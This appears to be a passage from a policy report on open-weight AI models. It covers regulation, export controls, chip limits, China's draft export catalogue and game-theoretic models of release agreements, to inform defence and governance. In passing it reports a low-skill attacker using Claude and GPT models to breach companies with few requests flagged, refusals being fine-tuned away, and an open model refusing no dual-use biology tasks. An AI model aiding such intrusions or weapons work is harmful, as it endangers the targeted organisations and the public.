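Suppose a country has 100 users of a closed model and must choose between a strict rule and a light one. Each user of the closed model causes an expected harm of 1 under the strict rule and 2 under the light rule, so lawmakers choose the strict rule and total harm is 100. Then a foreign company publishes a model that nobody can monitor and that causes a harm of 6 per user. If the strict rule would drive 30 users to the foreign model, total harm under that rule would be 70 + 180 = 250. Under the light rule, nobody would switch and total harm would be 200. Lawmakers therefore choose the light rule, and harm doubles from 100 to 200 even though nobody uses the foreign model.

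*Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) calls this kind of result the "Poisoned Apple" effect. The paper studies commerce rather than safety. Two people, Alice and Bob, each choose an AI model to bargain for them, and a regulator chooses the rules, such as whether the models may exchange messages and how many rounds of offers they get. The regulator expects each side to pick its best model given the other's choice, and selects the rules that produce the fairest result.

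In the paper's main example, four models are available at first. Under the best rules, Alice earns 0.49, Bob earns 0.50, and fairness is 1.00. Alice then releases a fifth model. If the rules stayed the same, she would use it and fairness would fall to 0.976. The regulator therefore switches to rules under which fairness is 0.99 and neither side wants to use the new model. Alice now earns 0.52 and Bob 0.46, so she gains from the release even though she doesn't use the model.

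To find out how common this is, Shapira and colleagues used records of 80,100 games between 13 language models, collected for other research. They took every possible set of two or more of these models, added one more, and worked out which rules the regulator would then choose. This gave 53,079 releases for each combination of game type and regulatory goal. Many releases helped one side and hurt the other, and in up to about three in ten of those cases, the rules changed even though neither side used the new model. After 43–53% of all releases, the old rules no longer best served the regulator's goal.

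Letting the regulator ban one model often made the problem worse. In bargaining games with a fairness goal, it raised the share of affected cases from 25.0% to 40.6%. A new release could lead the regulator both to ban a different model and to change the rules. The effect shrank only when the regulator could ban many models, which is hard to do with weights people have already downloaded.

These results show that the effect can arise with real language models, but not that an open release has weakened an actual law. The regulator in the games knows exactly how everyone will respond, while lawmakers have to guess how many users would switch, and much of their information comes from companies that would benefit from lighter rules. A lab could gain from a Chinese release by persuading lawmakers that the lab will lose customers, even if it loses none.

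The June order does not support this account. The Commerce Department lifted the order after Anthropic improved its safeguards and before K3 was available.

### Foreign open weights in European and American law

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

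By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token of text for each weight in use. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion weights at a time, so it would pass the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen3, a much smaller model, on 36 trillion tokens. Moonshot therefore probably has the same duties in Europe as OpenAI, which include testing for systemic risks, reducing them and reporting serious incidents.

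Moonshot might not qualify for the exemption anyway. The Kimi K3 licence requires some large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement, according to TechInformed. The European Commission's guidelines exclude licences that restrict use in this way from the exemption.

Enforcing those duties against a Chinese developer would be harder. From August 2026 the Act lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to withdraw a model. That could end Moonshot's sales in Europe, but it wouldn't remove the copies Europeans already have. Someone who fine-tunes away a model's refusals also escapes most of the Act's duties for developers. The guidelines generally treat a person who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, and removing refusals takes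 far less.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Kimi K3.1 Pro would have to be trained on about 160 trillion tokens to reach it, so the law probably doesn't cover the model. Most of the law's duties also apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These limits exempt small American companies and most Chinese developers.

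Three proposals in Congress in December 2026 would let a new federal regulator block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Officials could enforce such a rule against Meta, which has staff, servers and customers in the United States. They couldn't stop the Chinese company Moonshot from publishing a model in China, though they could stop American cloud companies from hosting it and American businesses from using it. Unless Beijing applied a similar rule, the approval requirement would delay American open models more than Chinese ones.

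### Whom a restriction delays

Even when a substitute is certain to arrive, some people will get it sooner than others. Commey built a mathematical model around this difference. A lab has an AI system that can help both attackers and defenders, and there are four things it can do:

- keep control of access;
- give selected defenders early access and publish the weights later;
- publish the weights at once with default safeguards;
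- publish them at once with almost no safeguards.

The people affected are sophisticated attackers such as states and organised criminals, opportunistic attackers who use whatever is easy to get, and defenders such as the volunteers who maintain open-source software.

If the lab keeps control, defenders and sophisticated attackers look for a substitute. They might steal weights, distil the system, buy access through an intermediary or download a foreign model. Each group finds one at a constant rate of λ per year, so its average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's starting values for λ are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Attackers wait less because they can use methods that most defenders can't.

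The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt), where λ is the yearly rate at which such groups find one. After one year, it is 39% for the attackers and 50% for the defenders. If the system is equally useful to both, publishing it adds more to the defenders' expected ability, because a larger share of them would still lack a substitute. But opportunistic attackers seldom look for a substitute, so they gain nearly all of the capability from a release.

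Faster substitution by sophisticated attackers strengthens the case for publishing, because withholding the system keeps less from them. In a simplified version of the model, publishing becomes better than control when the attackers' rate exceeds

λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ)

Here ρ is the discount rate, which sets how much less a future harm counts than a present one. The term θ is how much worse publishing would be than control if these attackers never obtained a substitute, divided by the harm they would do with the capability from the start.

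With Commey's discount rate of 0.35 and θ = 0.6, the threshold is 0.525, so publishing is better if attackers would find a substitute within about 1.9 years on average. With θ = 0.9, the threshold is 3.15, so the average wait must be under four months. If θ is 1 or more, perhaps because opportunistic misuse is severe, control is better no matter how quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes. If θ is zero or less, publishing is always better.

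A Chinese open release doesn't fit this formula perfectly, because the formula changes only the attackers' rate. When Moonshot publishes a model, defenders can download it too, so they would gain less from an American release, which favours keeping control. Opportunistic attackers can also download it, so an American lab prevents less misuse by keeping control, which favours publishing. Because these effects work against each other, a foreign release doesn't necessarily make it wise for an American lab to publish its own model.

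Commey also ran a fuller version of the model with 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. The table shows how often each policy came out best.

| Policy | Share of settings where it is best |
|---|---:|
| Publish at once with default safeguards | 43.6% |
| Selected defenders first, public later | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Publish at once with almost no safeguards | 6.8% |

Commey chose the input ranges for illustration and did not estimate them from data, so these shares are not the probabilities that each policy is right. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of settings with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. In the main set, controlled access was best in 2.5% of settings where opportunistic misuse was lowest and 38.2% where it was highest. The assumed benefits of open access mattered at least as much as the speed of substitution. Anyone who wants to use the model to defend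 a particular rule would first have to measure its inputs, and most of them have no good measurements.

### Whether defenders can act first

Giving defenders early access is useful only if they finish their work before attackers have a comparable system. Suppose defenders put protections in place at a rate μ, attackers find a substitute at a rate λ, and the lab publishes after τ years. Commey shows that the chance of the defenders finishing first is

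μ/(μ + λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The fraction is the defenders' chance of winning the race if the lab never publishes. The term in brackets is the chance that somebody finishes before the lab publishes.

| Defenders' average time | Attackers' average time | Early-access period | Chance that defenders finish first |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 2 years (μ = 0.5) | 3 months (λ = 4) | 1 year | 11% |
| 2 years (μ = 0.5) | 3 months (λ = 4) | Unlimited | 11% |
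| 3 months (μ = 4) | 3 months (λ = 4) | 1 year | 50% |
| 4.8 months (μ = 2.5) | 12.6 months (λ = 0.95) | 1 year | 70% |

In the first row, lengthening the period achieves almost nothing, because attackers have usually found a substitute long before the year is over. Speeding up the defenders helps much more. Commey warns that λ is not the open-weight lag, since an attacker may steal a model before anyone publishes one, or need months to put a published model to use.

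*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) studies the same race in more detail. In its game, a lab decides how long defenders have a new model before everyone gets it. A defender has to find a flaw, write a fix, test it and ship it, while an attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit. Each week, each side attempts one step and succeeds with a probability that depends on its AI model. A shipped fix takes another nine weeks to reach all users.

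They set these probabilities for five models, ending with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker needs about seven weeks on average and the defender about ten. If the attacker has only Opus 4.6, it needs almost twelve weeks, so the defender usually ships first. When both sides get a better model at the same time, the attacker keeps its lead. In the game, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34.

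For the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws at stake, the lab does best by giving defenders 24 weeks of exclusive access. This lowers the frequency of attacks to 0.27, from 0.34 under an immediate public release. Anthropic gave similar early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Mozilla reportedly used that access to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox.

The probabilities are rough estimates that Landolt and colleagues got by asking GPT-5.1 to play five security experts and judge from test results. When they varied the probabilities across the range of the simulated experts' answers, early access for defenders remained the best choice in 80–95% of cases, though with one flaw the best early-access period for the Mythos release was only about 12 weeks.

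Their game also assumes that the attacker stays one generation behind until the lab releases the new model, which rules out a foreign developer publishing a substitute first. Commey's formula includes that risk. Twenty-four weeks is about five and a half months, and the British tests found open models four to seven months behind on hacking, so a Chinese release could arrive before the period ended or shortly after it.

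Both analyses support giving defenders early access rather than keeping a model from everyone. But the June order at first cut off British hospitals and American banks along with hostile states. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department also authorised release to specific trusted partners, which is closer to the early access that both analyses support.

### What a restriction still buys

The best defence of unilateral restrictions is that they can be worthwhile even if they are temporary. AISI calls the lag between closed and open models "preparation time", in which defenders can use the strongest closed models before attackers get similar ones without safeguards. In Landolt and colleagues' game, fixing a flaw takes about ten weeks and getting the fix to all users takes nine more. The total of 19 weeks, or a little over four months, is shorter than the lag of six to seven months that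 Epoch AI estimated in October, but slightly longer than the lower of AISI's two estimates, which is four months.

The delay gained by restricting AI models does little for a country whose organisations are slow to install updates. Epoch AI's Firefox result shows that a fix can help attackers if developers publish it before users receive it. Restrictions therefore work best alongside faster security updates.

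Restrictions may also deter people who would misuse a model only if it were easy, but a hacking case Uren describes suggests this effect is weak. A man with little skill used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies, and the two models flagged only ten of his requests in more than 1,000 sessions. Uren thinks a provider can't distinguish criminal hacking from legitimate testing without understanding the user's intent. Uren also thinks the man could now carry out the same break-ins with Qwen 3.6 on his own computer.

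But a hosted service can check who its users are and close their accounts. Refusals may also deter more people in biology than in other fields, because fewer ordinary customers need the dangerous answers. It is therefore worrying that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks. An American rule against giving such help is less effective if a few minutes' search leads to a model that gives it, although the laboratory work remains difficult.

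The price of running a model does little to deter attackers. AISI estimated that one attempt at a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek did not get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

A restriction is most useful for the strongest models, because they have no open substitute yet. In July, no open model could match Mythos on ExploitBench. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at the hardest exploits. If Chinese developers do rely on distillation, a lab that withholds its most dangerous capability from the public also deprives them of the answers they would train on, which could delay an open equivalent.

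Control also lets a government react to a surprise. In June, a single letter led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone within about a day. No government, including China's, could switch off K3 for everyone after 27 July. According to Hall, Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable models from malicious people elsewhere. Stoica is probably right about any capability already half a year old. But if a country's own labs are the first to reach a new capability, the country can still gain several months and the ability to change its mind, even by acting alone.

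## What export controls can and cannot do about published weights

A country whose labs reach a capability first can keep it from foreigners only while the model stays on servers that the country or its companies control. Governments mostly try to do this with export controls, which require companies to get permission before they send listed goods, software or know-how abroad. These controls can cover a model's weights, the chips that train and run it, or dealings with the company that made it. After a developer publishes the weights, people can run the model without dealing with the developer, though they still need the chips.

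### American controls on weights

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the main American system of export controls. Its regulations don't apply to published technology or software, meaning anything made available to the public without limits on sharing it further. Posting a file on an open website counts as publishing. A company may therefore need a licence to send a private chip design to one customer in Shanghai, but it doesn't need one to post a similar design online for the whole world.

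The exemption lets scientists publish papers without asking the government, and it avoids conflicts with the constitutional right to free speech. After the encryption program PGP spread abroad over the internet, the government tested the limits of that right by investigating its programmer, Phil Zimmermann, for three years. It dropped the case in 1996. Courts then began to treat source code as speech, and in 2000 BIS let people publish encryption code if they notified the government. Weights may get less protection than code because nobody can read them.

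In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which introduced export licences for model weights. The rule covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025). BIS would normally refuse a licence if the recipient was headquartered outside the United States and 18 allied countries. Open-weight models were exempt, as was any closed model less powerful than the best open one.

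Under that last exemption, whenever a foreign developer published a stronger model, the American closed models it overtook would have dropped out of the controls. By Raschka's measure, the first closed model to match Kimi K3.1 Pro came out at the start of September 2026. If BIS had kept the rule and judged power by general ability, by early December the rule would have covered only about the last three months of American releases. The exemption was sensible, because a licence achieves little when foreigners can download something better, but it made the rule's coverage depend on how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones.

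The rule also covered weights that foreign companies produced on advanced chips subject to American controls. A Chinese lab that trained a large enough closed model on Nvidia chips would have needed an American licence to send the weights to a data centre in Malaysia, but would have needed none if it published them. The rule was meant to keep the strongest models secure, but it gave foreign labs a small reason to publish theirs.

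The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, write that nothing has replaced it and that Washington has no legal tool for controlling weights. They are right about published weights, but the June 2026 order to Anthropic showed that the Commerce Department can still restrict a particular closed model by letter.

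A new licensing rule could punish an American company for sending closed weights to an unauthorized customer, and could require the company to store them more securely. The rule would not affect Kimi K3, which a Chinese company published from China.

### Why scarce chips may lead labs to publish

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. According to the newsletter AI Central, the Biden administration tightened the limits every year and negotiated parallel controls with Japan and the Netherlands. The Trump administration then loosened them. Smart AI Trends (2026) reports that from 15 January 2026 BIS considered applications for some chips case by case instead of presuming refusal.

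To qualify, a chip had to have a "total processing performance" below 21,000. This is the number of operations the chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which puts it under the limit at 15,832. The newer B200 was well over it, at about 36,000.

Chinese labs remain short of computing power. According to Cheung and Wang, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% as much as the United States. Liang estimated that it took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. Cheung and Wang also put 2025 spending on AI at under $40 billion for China's biggest technology companies, against $350 billion or more for the top four in America.

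A shortage like this can give a lab a reason to publish a finished model's weights. Suppose a lab has 10,000 accelerators and needs 8,000 of them to train its next model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators to run Kimi K3, so the remaining 2,000 could run 31 copies of a model that size. If customers wanted enough service to occupy 300 copies, the lab would have to turn most of them away unless it stopped training. If it publishes the weights, other companies can run the other 269 copies, some of them on chips that the lab is not allowed to buy. The lab may earn little from those copies, but it gains users it could not have served.

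Webster lists this difficulty among the reasons for Chinese start-ups to publish their weights. An analyst quoted by Scientific American says Chinese labs talk about limited computing power "all the time", and that the shortage makes open release more attractive but doesn't fully explain the decision to publish.

Chip controls therefore slow the training of each Chinese model but make its developer more willing to publish it. Suppose that without controls, Chinese labs would match each new American model after two months and publish a third of their equivalents. With controls, they would take four months and publish nine-tenths. The controls would then delay each Chinese equivalent by two months and, for every ten American models, raise the number of free equivalents from about three to nine. A government worried about the Chinese army would probably still prefer the controls, but one worried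 about criminals using free models might not.

Published weights also help the Chinese chip industry. Cheung and Wang point out that when a lab publishes its weights, Huawei and other chipmakers can adapt their hardware and software to the model directly. This makes AI developers less dependent on CUDA, the Nvidia software that most of them use to program Nvidia's chips.

### Why chips still matter after publication

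A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Stored at 4 bits each, with 8 bits to a byte, they take up

2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

An accelerator such as Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model's 1,400 gigabytes of weights alone require at least 18. The model uses only a small fraction of its weights for each word fragment, but it may need different ones for the next, so a fast system keeps them all in memory. Users' conversations also take up memory, which is one reason Moonshot recommends far more than 18 accelerators.

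At a rental price of $2 per accelerator per hour, the bills would be as follows.

| Accelerators | Cost per hour | Cost per year |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 18 | $36 | $315,000 |
| 64 | $128 | $1.12 million |

These sums would deter a teenager, but not a criminal gang or a government ministry. A gang could rent 64 accelerators for a day for about $3,100. The cloud company would have a record of the rental and could refuse or report it, so cloud companies are a better place to look for misuse than the website that hosts the download.

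Chip controls restrict large operations more than small ones. If a system of 64 accelerators could run 200 hacking agents at once, a state that wanted to run 10,000 would need 3,200 accelerators. Without access to foreign chips or clouds, it might run only a few hundred agents. The controls do not stop people from running small models on laptops, and those models improve every year.

An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little for China's own security. The engineer argued that most people lack the computing power to use the models on a threatening scale, and that the United States, which has enough, already has stronger models. The engineer underrates what people can do with a few copies on rented computers, but the argument helps explain why Chinese officials have let the releases continue.

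Chinese chips are also getting good enough to replace American ones in training. The food-delivery company Meituan trained LongCat-2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, entirely on Chinese processors. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the model performed as well as models OpenAI and Anthropic had released in February. Triolo, an analyst quoted in the article, said this "would have been inconceivable in October 2022". So the chip controls have given the United States time, and how much more they give it depends largely on how many chips Chinese factories can make.

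### Distillation and the threat of sanctions

After Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, American officials turned their attention to how the company had made it. On 21 July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions against Chinese labs that had built their models on "theft". He said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. The next day Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable.

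Traces of an American model are weaker evidence of deliberate copying than Bessent implied. The internet is full of text that Claude and ChatGPT wrote, and a lab that trains on web pages will pick up some of its patterns without opening an account. Records of false identities, shared payment details or coordinated requests from thousands of accounts would be much better evidence, and Anthropic and OpenAI hold such records for their own services.

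The difference matters because distillation is an ordinary technique. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) gives three reasons to punish fraud but not distillation. A ban would be unenforceable, since any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. Even an effective ban would protect two or three leading labs at the expense of every other developer. Distillation also explains less of China's progress than many officials believe. DeepSeek's R1 owed its efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and Moonshot developed its own method for making groups of agents work together.

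Fedasiuk therefore expects that ending the fraud would slow Chinese labs but not stop them. If that is right, enforcement could lengthen the open-weight lag, which would help a government that restricts its own labs. The size of the effect depends on how much each lab relies on answers from American models, which outsiders know little about.

Sanctions would harm a Chinese company more than they would limit the spread of its models. BIS put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on its Entity List in January 2025, so American companies need a licence to supply it with controlled goods and technology. Z.ai has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Treasury sanctions would go further by forbidding Americans to do business with a company. If the Treasury imposed them on Moonshot, large American hosts could not sign the agreement that the Kimi K3 licence requires of them. The sanctions would have little effect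 on a student who already has the weights or on a host in Brazil.

Such sanctions could even encourage open releases, because a company gives up less by publishing a model if the law already prevents it from selling access to Americans. Sanctions reduce R, the forgone sales in the release condition. They also reduce what the company can earn from hosting agreements, so the net effect depends on which of the two falls more.

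American law may also limit what the president can do. The main sanctions statute bars restrictions on "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exception when they blocked orders against TikTok. A user of Kimi K3 could argue that its weights are informational materials too, though a court might disagree.

Cheung and Wang note that by July some people in Washington were discussing bans on open-weight models by country of origin, and labels showing where a model came from. Derivative models make such rules hard to write. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, built a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen. If American law treated that model as Chinese, a ban would affect a friendly government. If it didn't, anyone could get round the ban by fine-tuning Qwen slightly and renaming it.

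A narrower ban, such as the October 2026 order that federal civilian agencies stop using Chinese AI products, is easier to enforce because agencies keep inventories of their software and have officials who can check them. The order may protect government data and takes some customers away from Chinese companies, but criminals and foreign armies can still use the same models.

### China's Announcement No. 48

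American export controls cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights, but Chinese controls can. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of controlled exports. One part of the catalogue lists technologies that nobody may export, and the other lists those whose export the government restricts, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The ministries invited comments until 15 November in Announcement No. 48 (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026).

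The ministries would ban the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict 26, according to Xie and Huang (2026) in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. The draft would ban the export of large models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive category in its data law, and of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code. It would restrict the export of technology that uses AI to help find software vulnerabilities.

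A large model would be restricted if it met any one of three tests, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which goes through the draft list item by item:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

Chan (2026) points out in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters. A threshold based on size is likely to catch more Chinese models than one based on training compute. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, probably falls short of 10²⁶ operations, which is also the threshold in California's SB 53. A developer could avoid the size threshold by keeping its model at 1.9 trillion parameters.

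The top-ten test is harder to avoid, but whether it covers a model depends on that model's competitors. AKE's *China* (2026) reports that independent evaluators placed Kimi K3 third among all model families on several combined benchmarks, so it would have met the test in July. If American labs then filled the top ten with newer models, Kimi K3 could drop off the list unchanged. A developer just inside the top ten might have to wait only a few weeks for its model to fall outside the test. Like the Diffusion Rule, which exempted weaker closed models, the test restricts frontier models but not older ones.

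What a company needs for a restricted model depends on how it sends the model abroad.

| What the company does with a restricted model | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells hosted access through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| Puts a lightweight version on a user's device | Outside the controls |
| Runs it on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence available |
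| Installs it on a customer's servers abroad | Ordinary licence |
| Shares weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

The ministry's spokesperson said that automatic licences would let companies export essentially as soon as they filed. For ordinary licences, China's general rules on technology exports give officials up to nine weeks: 30 working days to decide on the initial application and 15 more to approve the contract.

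The draft therefore treats some private transfers more strictly than public ones. Moonshot would need an ordinary licence to install a restricted model on one German bank's servers, but would get an automatic one if it released the model to everyone, including the bank. This makes sense if the ministries want to protect open source and know that they cannot control a file once it is public. It makes little sense if they want to limit who gets the model, because a bank is easier to monitor than the whole internet. A developer facing a slow review for one customer might decide to publish instead.

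### The duty to register

The draft list did not take effect immediately, but companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies the day the ministries announced it. The duty covers transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad, and sales that put the technology's Chinese owner under foreign control. It also covers exports already under way. The announcement requires exporters to state the recipient, destination country, intended use and expected value, which suits a contract with one customer better than a free download.

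The announcement sets out no procedure for refusing a registration, so registration is not a licence. It resembles the American rule of 2000 that required people who published encryption code to notify the government. Officials learn what a company plans to release and can then object by other means.

DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their registrations within a week. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, announced this on 22 October and said the companies had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights" (Stan 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*). The word "cleared" in the headline overstates what registration does, and foreigners were already using both companies' models.

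The next evening, MiniMax confirmed to the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had also registered. Its registration covered some recently released models and others it expected to release, so the process could cover publication in advance. Its shares had risen more than 16% that day, according to Eastmoney's *MiniMax：完成若干模型的开源及海外授权使用所需商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). The company issued its notice after the market closed, so any investors reacting to the registration must have learned of it from the CCTV-linked post. They may have feared until then that Beijing would stop the releases.

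Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, while the registration duty was in force. The model had 2.8 trillion parameters, well above the size threshold. The new system therefore did not prevent the strongest Chinese open release of the autumn.

The comment period ended on 15 November. The announcement gives no date for a final catalogue, and companies must keep registering until one takes effect. On 16 November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max as a hosted service without releasing its weights. The model, at 2.4 trillion parameters, exceeds the threshold too, but hosted access is exempt. The timing alone doesn't show that the draft influenced Alibaba, which had commercial reasons to keep the model closed.

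### Whether the draft favours open release

The draft is milder than the measures officials discussed in July. That month, the commerce ministry asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreigners' downloads of weights while still letting them use hosted models, according to the Financial Times report summarised by OODA Loop. RANE (2026) adds that officials considered making leaks of private AI technology an offence under the National Security Law and restricting the funding of AI start-ups. By October the ministry was offering automatic licences for foreigners' downloads of weights.

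Some Chinese scholars also wanted stricter rules. At a court roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed that developers file basic open-source technology with regulators, put frontier technology through a security assessment, and in principle never publish technology central to national security. Huang Li, another scholar, proposed banning the publication of any model whose weights could help people work out how to make biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. The draft has similar tiers, but it puts open releases of frontier models in a much less strict tier than Chen proposed.

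Still, the draft would give the government a new way to stop releases, because publishing a frontier model would require an export licence, even if the licence is automatic. According to JRJ's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the Foreign Trade Law authorises the ministries to adjust the catalogue themselves. They could later withdraw the automatic licence for open releases without passing a new law or affecting hosted access. An ordinary nine-week review would lengthen a three-month open-weight lag to about five months, and a refusal would keep the weights private.

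Beijing could already stop a release informally, as Webster emphasises. A licence requirement adds a routine point at which companies must tell officials about a release, and a legal ground for punishing those that don't. It also makes it easier to restrict one kind of model at a time. Webster argued in August that Beijing was committed to both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them, and the draft lets it put off that decision.

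Beijing has a practical reason to wait before restricting open-weight models. Chinese researchers have proposed that the government restrict a technology only if China leads in it, if foreign buyers cannot easily get it elsewhere, and if the restriction would not harm China too much. According to Personal Learnings, a site that reposted a summary of the proposal, they modelled it on American practice. Open-weight models do not currently meet the second condition, because foreign users who could no longer download Chinese models could turn to Amazon's Ergo, which is only about three months further behind the closed frontier than the Chinese models are.

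The ministry has also promised to ease technology exports for capacity-building among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 founding countries. This promise matters only for technology that members cannot already download. If Beijing relies on preferential access to attract members, it will have more reason to keep some models private.

Hacking ability could force a choice sooner. The draft bans AI technology for generating malicious code but offers automatic licences for open-source releases. The ministry's explanation leaves unclear how officials would treat a general model that is very good at writing exploits. If they counted that skill as a banned technology, the developer could not publish the model. Moonshot reduced the skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights, which may be how Chinese labs avoid the question for now. A lab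 that released a model without reducing this skill would test whether the automatic licences cover it.

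## What agreements on open release could hold

The fifth premise is that restrictions on published models need the agreement of the countries whose developers publish them. No court could force the United States or China to keep such an agreement. It would last only while each government expected to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. That expectation would depend on what a release is worth, how soon others would notice it and how they would respond.

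### When restraint pays

Game theorists study promises of this kind as repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice many times. Suppose that every six months the United States and China each decide whether to let their developers publish a new model with some dangerous ability. In each of these periods, a country's payoff is

- **R** if neither country publishes;
- **T** if it publishes alone;
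- **P** if both publish.

Here R is each country's payoff when neither publishes, not the forgone sales in the release condition. If T, the payoff to publishing alone, is larger than R, each country has a reason to publish while the other holds back. If R is also larger than P, the payoff when both publish, both countries do better when neither publishes than when both do.

A government weights the next period's payoff by δ, a number between 0 and 1. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 in six months is worth 9 today. An impatient government has a low δ, and so does one that expects the agreement to collapse soon anyway.

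Suppose both countries hold back until one of them publishes, and both publish in every period after that. A country that keeps its promise gets R each time, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A country that breaks it gets T once and P from then on, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the promise is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Suppose a government's payoff is 4 if it alone breaks the agreement (T), 3 if both sides keep it (R) and 1 if both break it (P). The agreement can hold only if δ, the weight each government gives the next period's payoff relative to the current one, is at least 1/3. Few governments are impatient enough to have a δ below that.

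But this formula assumes that retaliation ends the cheater's advantage. Nobody can recall a published model, and foreign users who have built tools around it may go on using it for years. If the release also pays g in every later period, the condition becomes

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P − g)

| Lasting gain from a release (g) | Lowest δ at which restraint holds |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
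| 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 2 | No δ below 1 is enough |

At g = 2, the cheater gets 1 + 2 = 3 in each period after retaliation begins. It would get the same from restraint, so retaliation leaves it no worse off.

The table probably overstates the difficulty, because published models go out of date. If g starts at 2 and halves every period, restraint holds again once δ reaches about 0.56. A release that sets a lasting technical standard would threaten an agreement more than one that people replace within a year. According to Sharma, dependence on Chinese models is still weak, so g is probably fairly small.

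### Hidden breaches, leaks and outsiders

Other countries can see a breach of an agreement not to publish models on the day it happens, and can download the model and test it, which is a great advantage over most arms control. If a breach stayed hidden for *k* periods, the cheater would collect T in each of them, and the condition (with g = 0) would be δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). A breach that took four periods to discover would raise the minimum δ from 0.33 to 0.76. A promise not to train a powerful model in private has this weakness because a breach can stay hidden.

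Developers in other countries make restraint less valuable. Let q be the chance in each period that an outsider publishes an equivalent model, after which China and the United States both get P. The agreement can then hold only if δ(1 − q) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). At q = 1/2, δ has to be at least 2/3, and once q reaches 2/3, no δ below 1 is enough. The agreement would therefore need to include France and any other country whose developers were close to the limit.

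Leaks cause a different problem, because a government cannot easily distinguish a theft from a deliberate release that its rival calls a theft. In 2023, someone posted Meta's first Llama weights on the forum 4chan about a week after Meta had offered them to researchers. In January 2024, an employee of a Mistral customer leaked a model that the customer had early access to. If the rule were permanent retaliation, one such leak could end the agreement. Under a more forgiving rule, governments would retaliate for one period and then return to restraint. The agreement could then survive accidents, but governments would have to be more patient. With g = 0, this rule works if δ is at least (T − R)/(R − P), which is 1/2 in the example.

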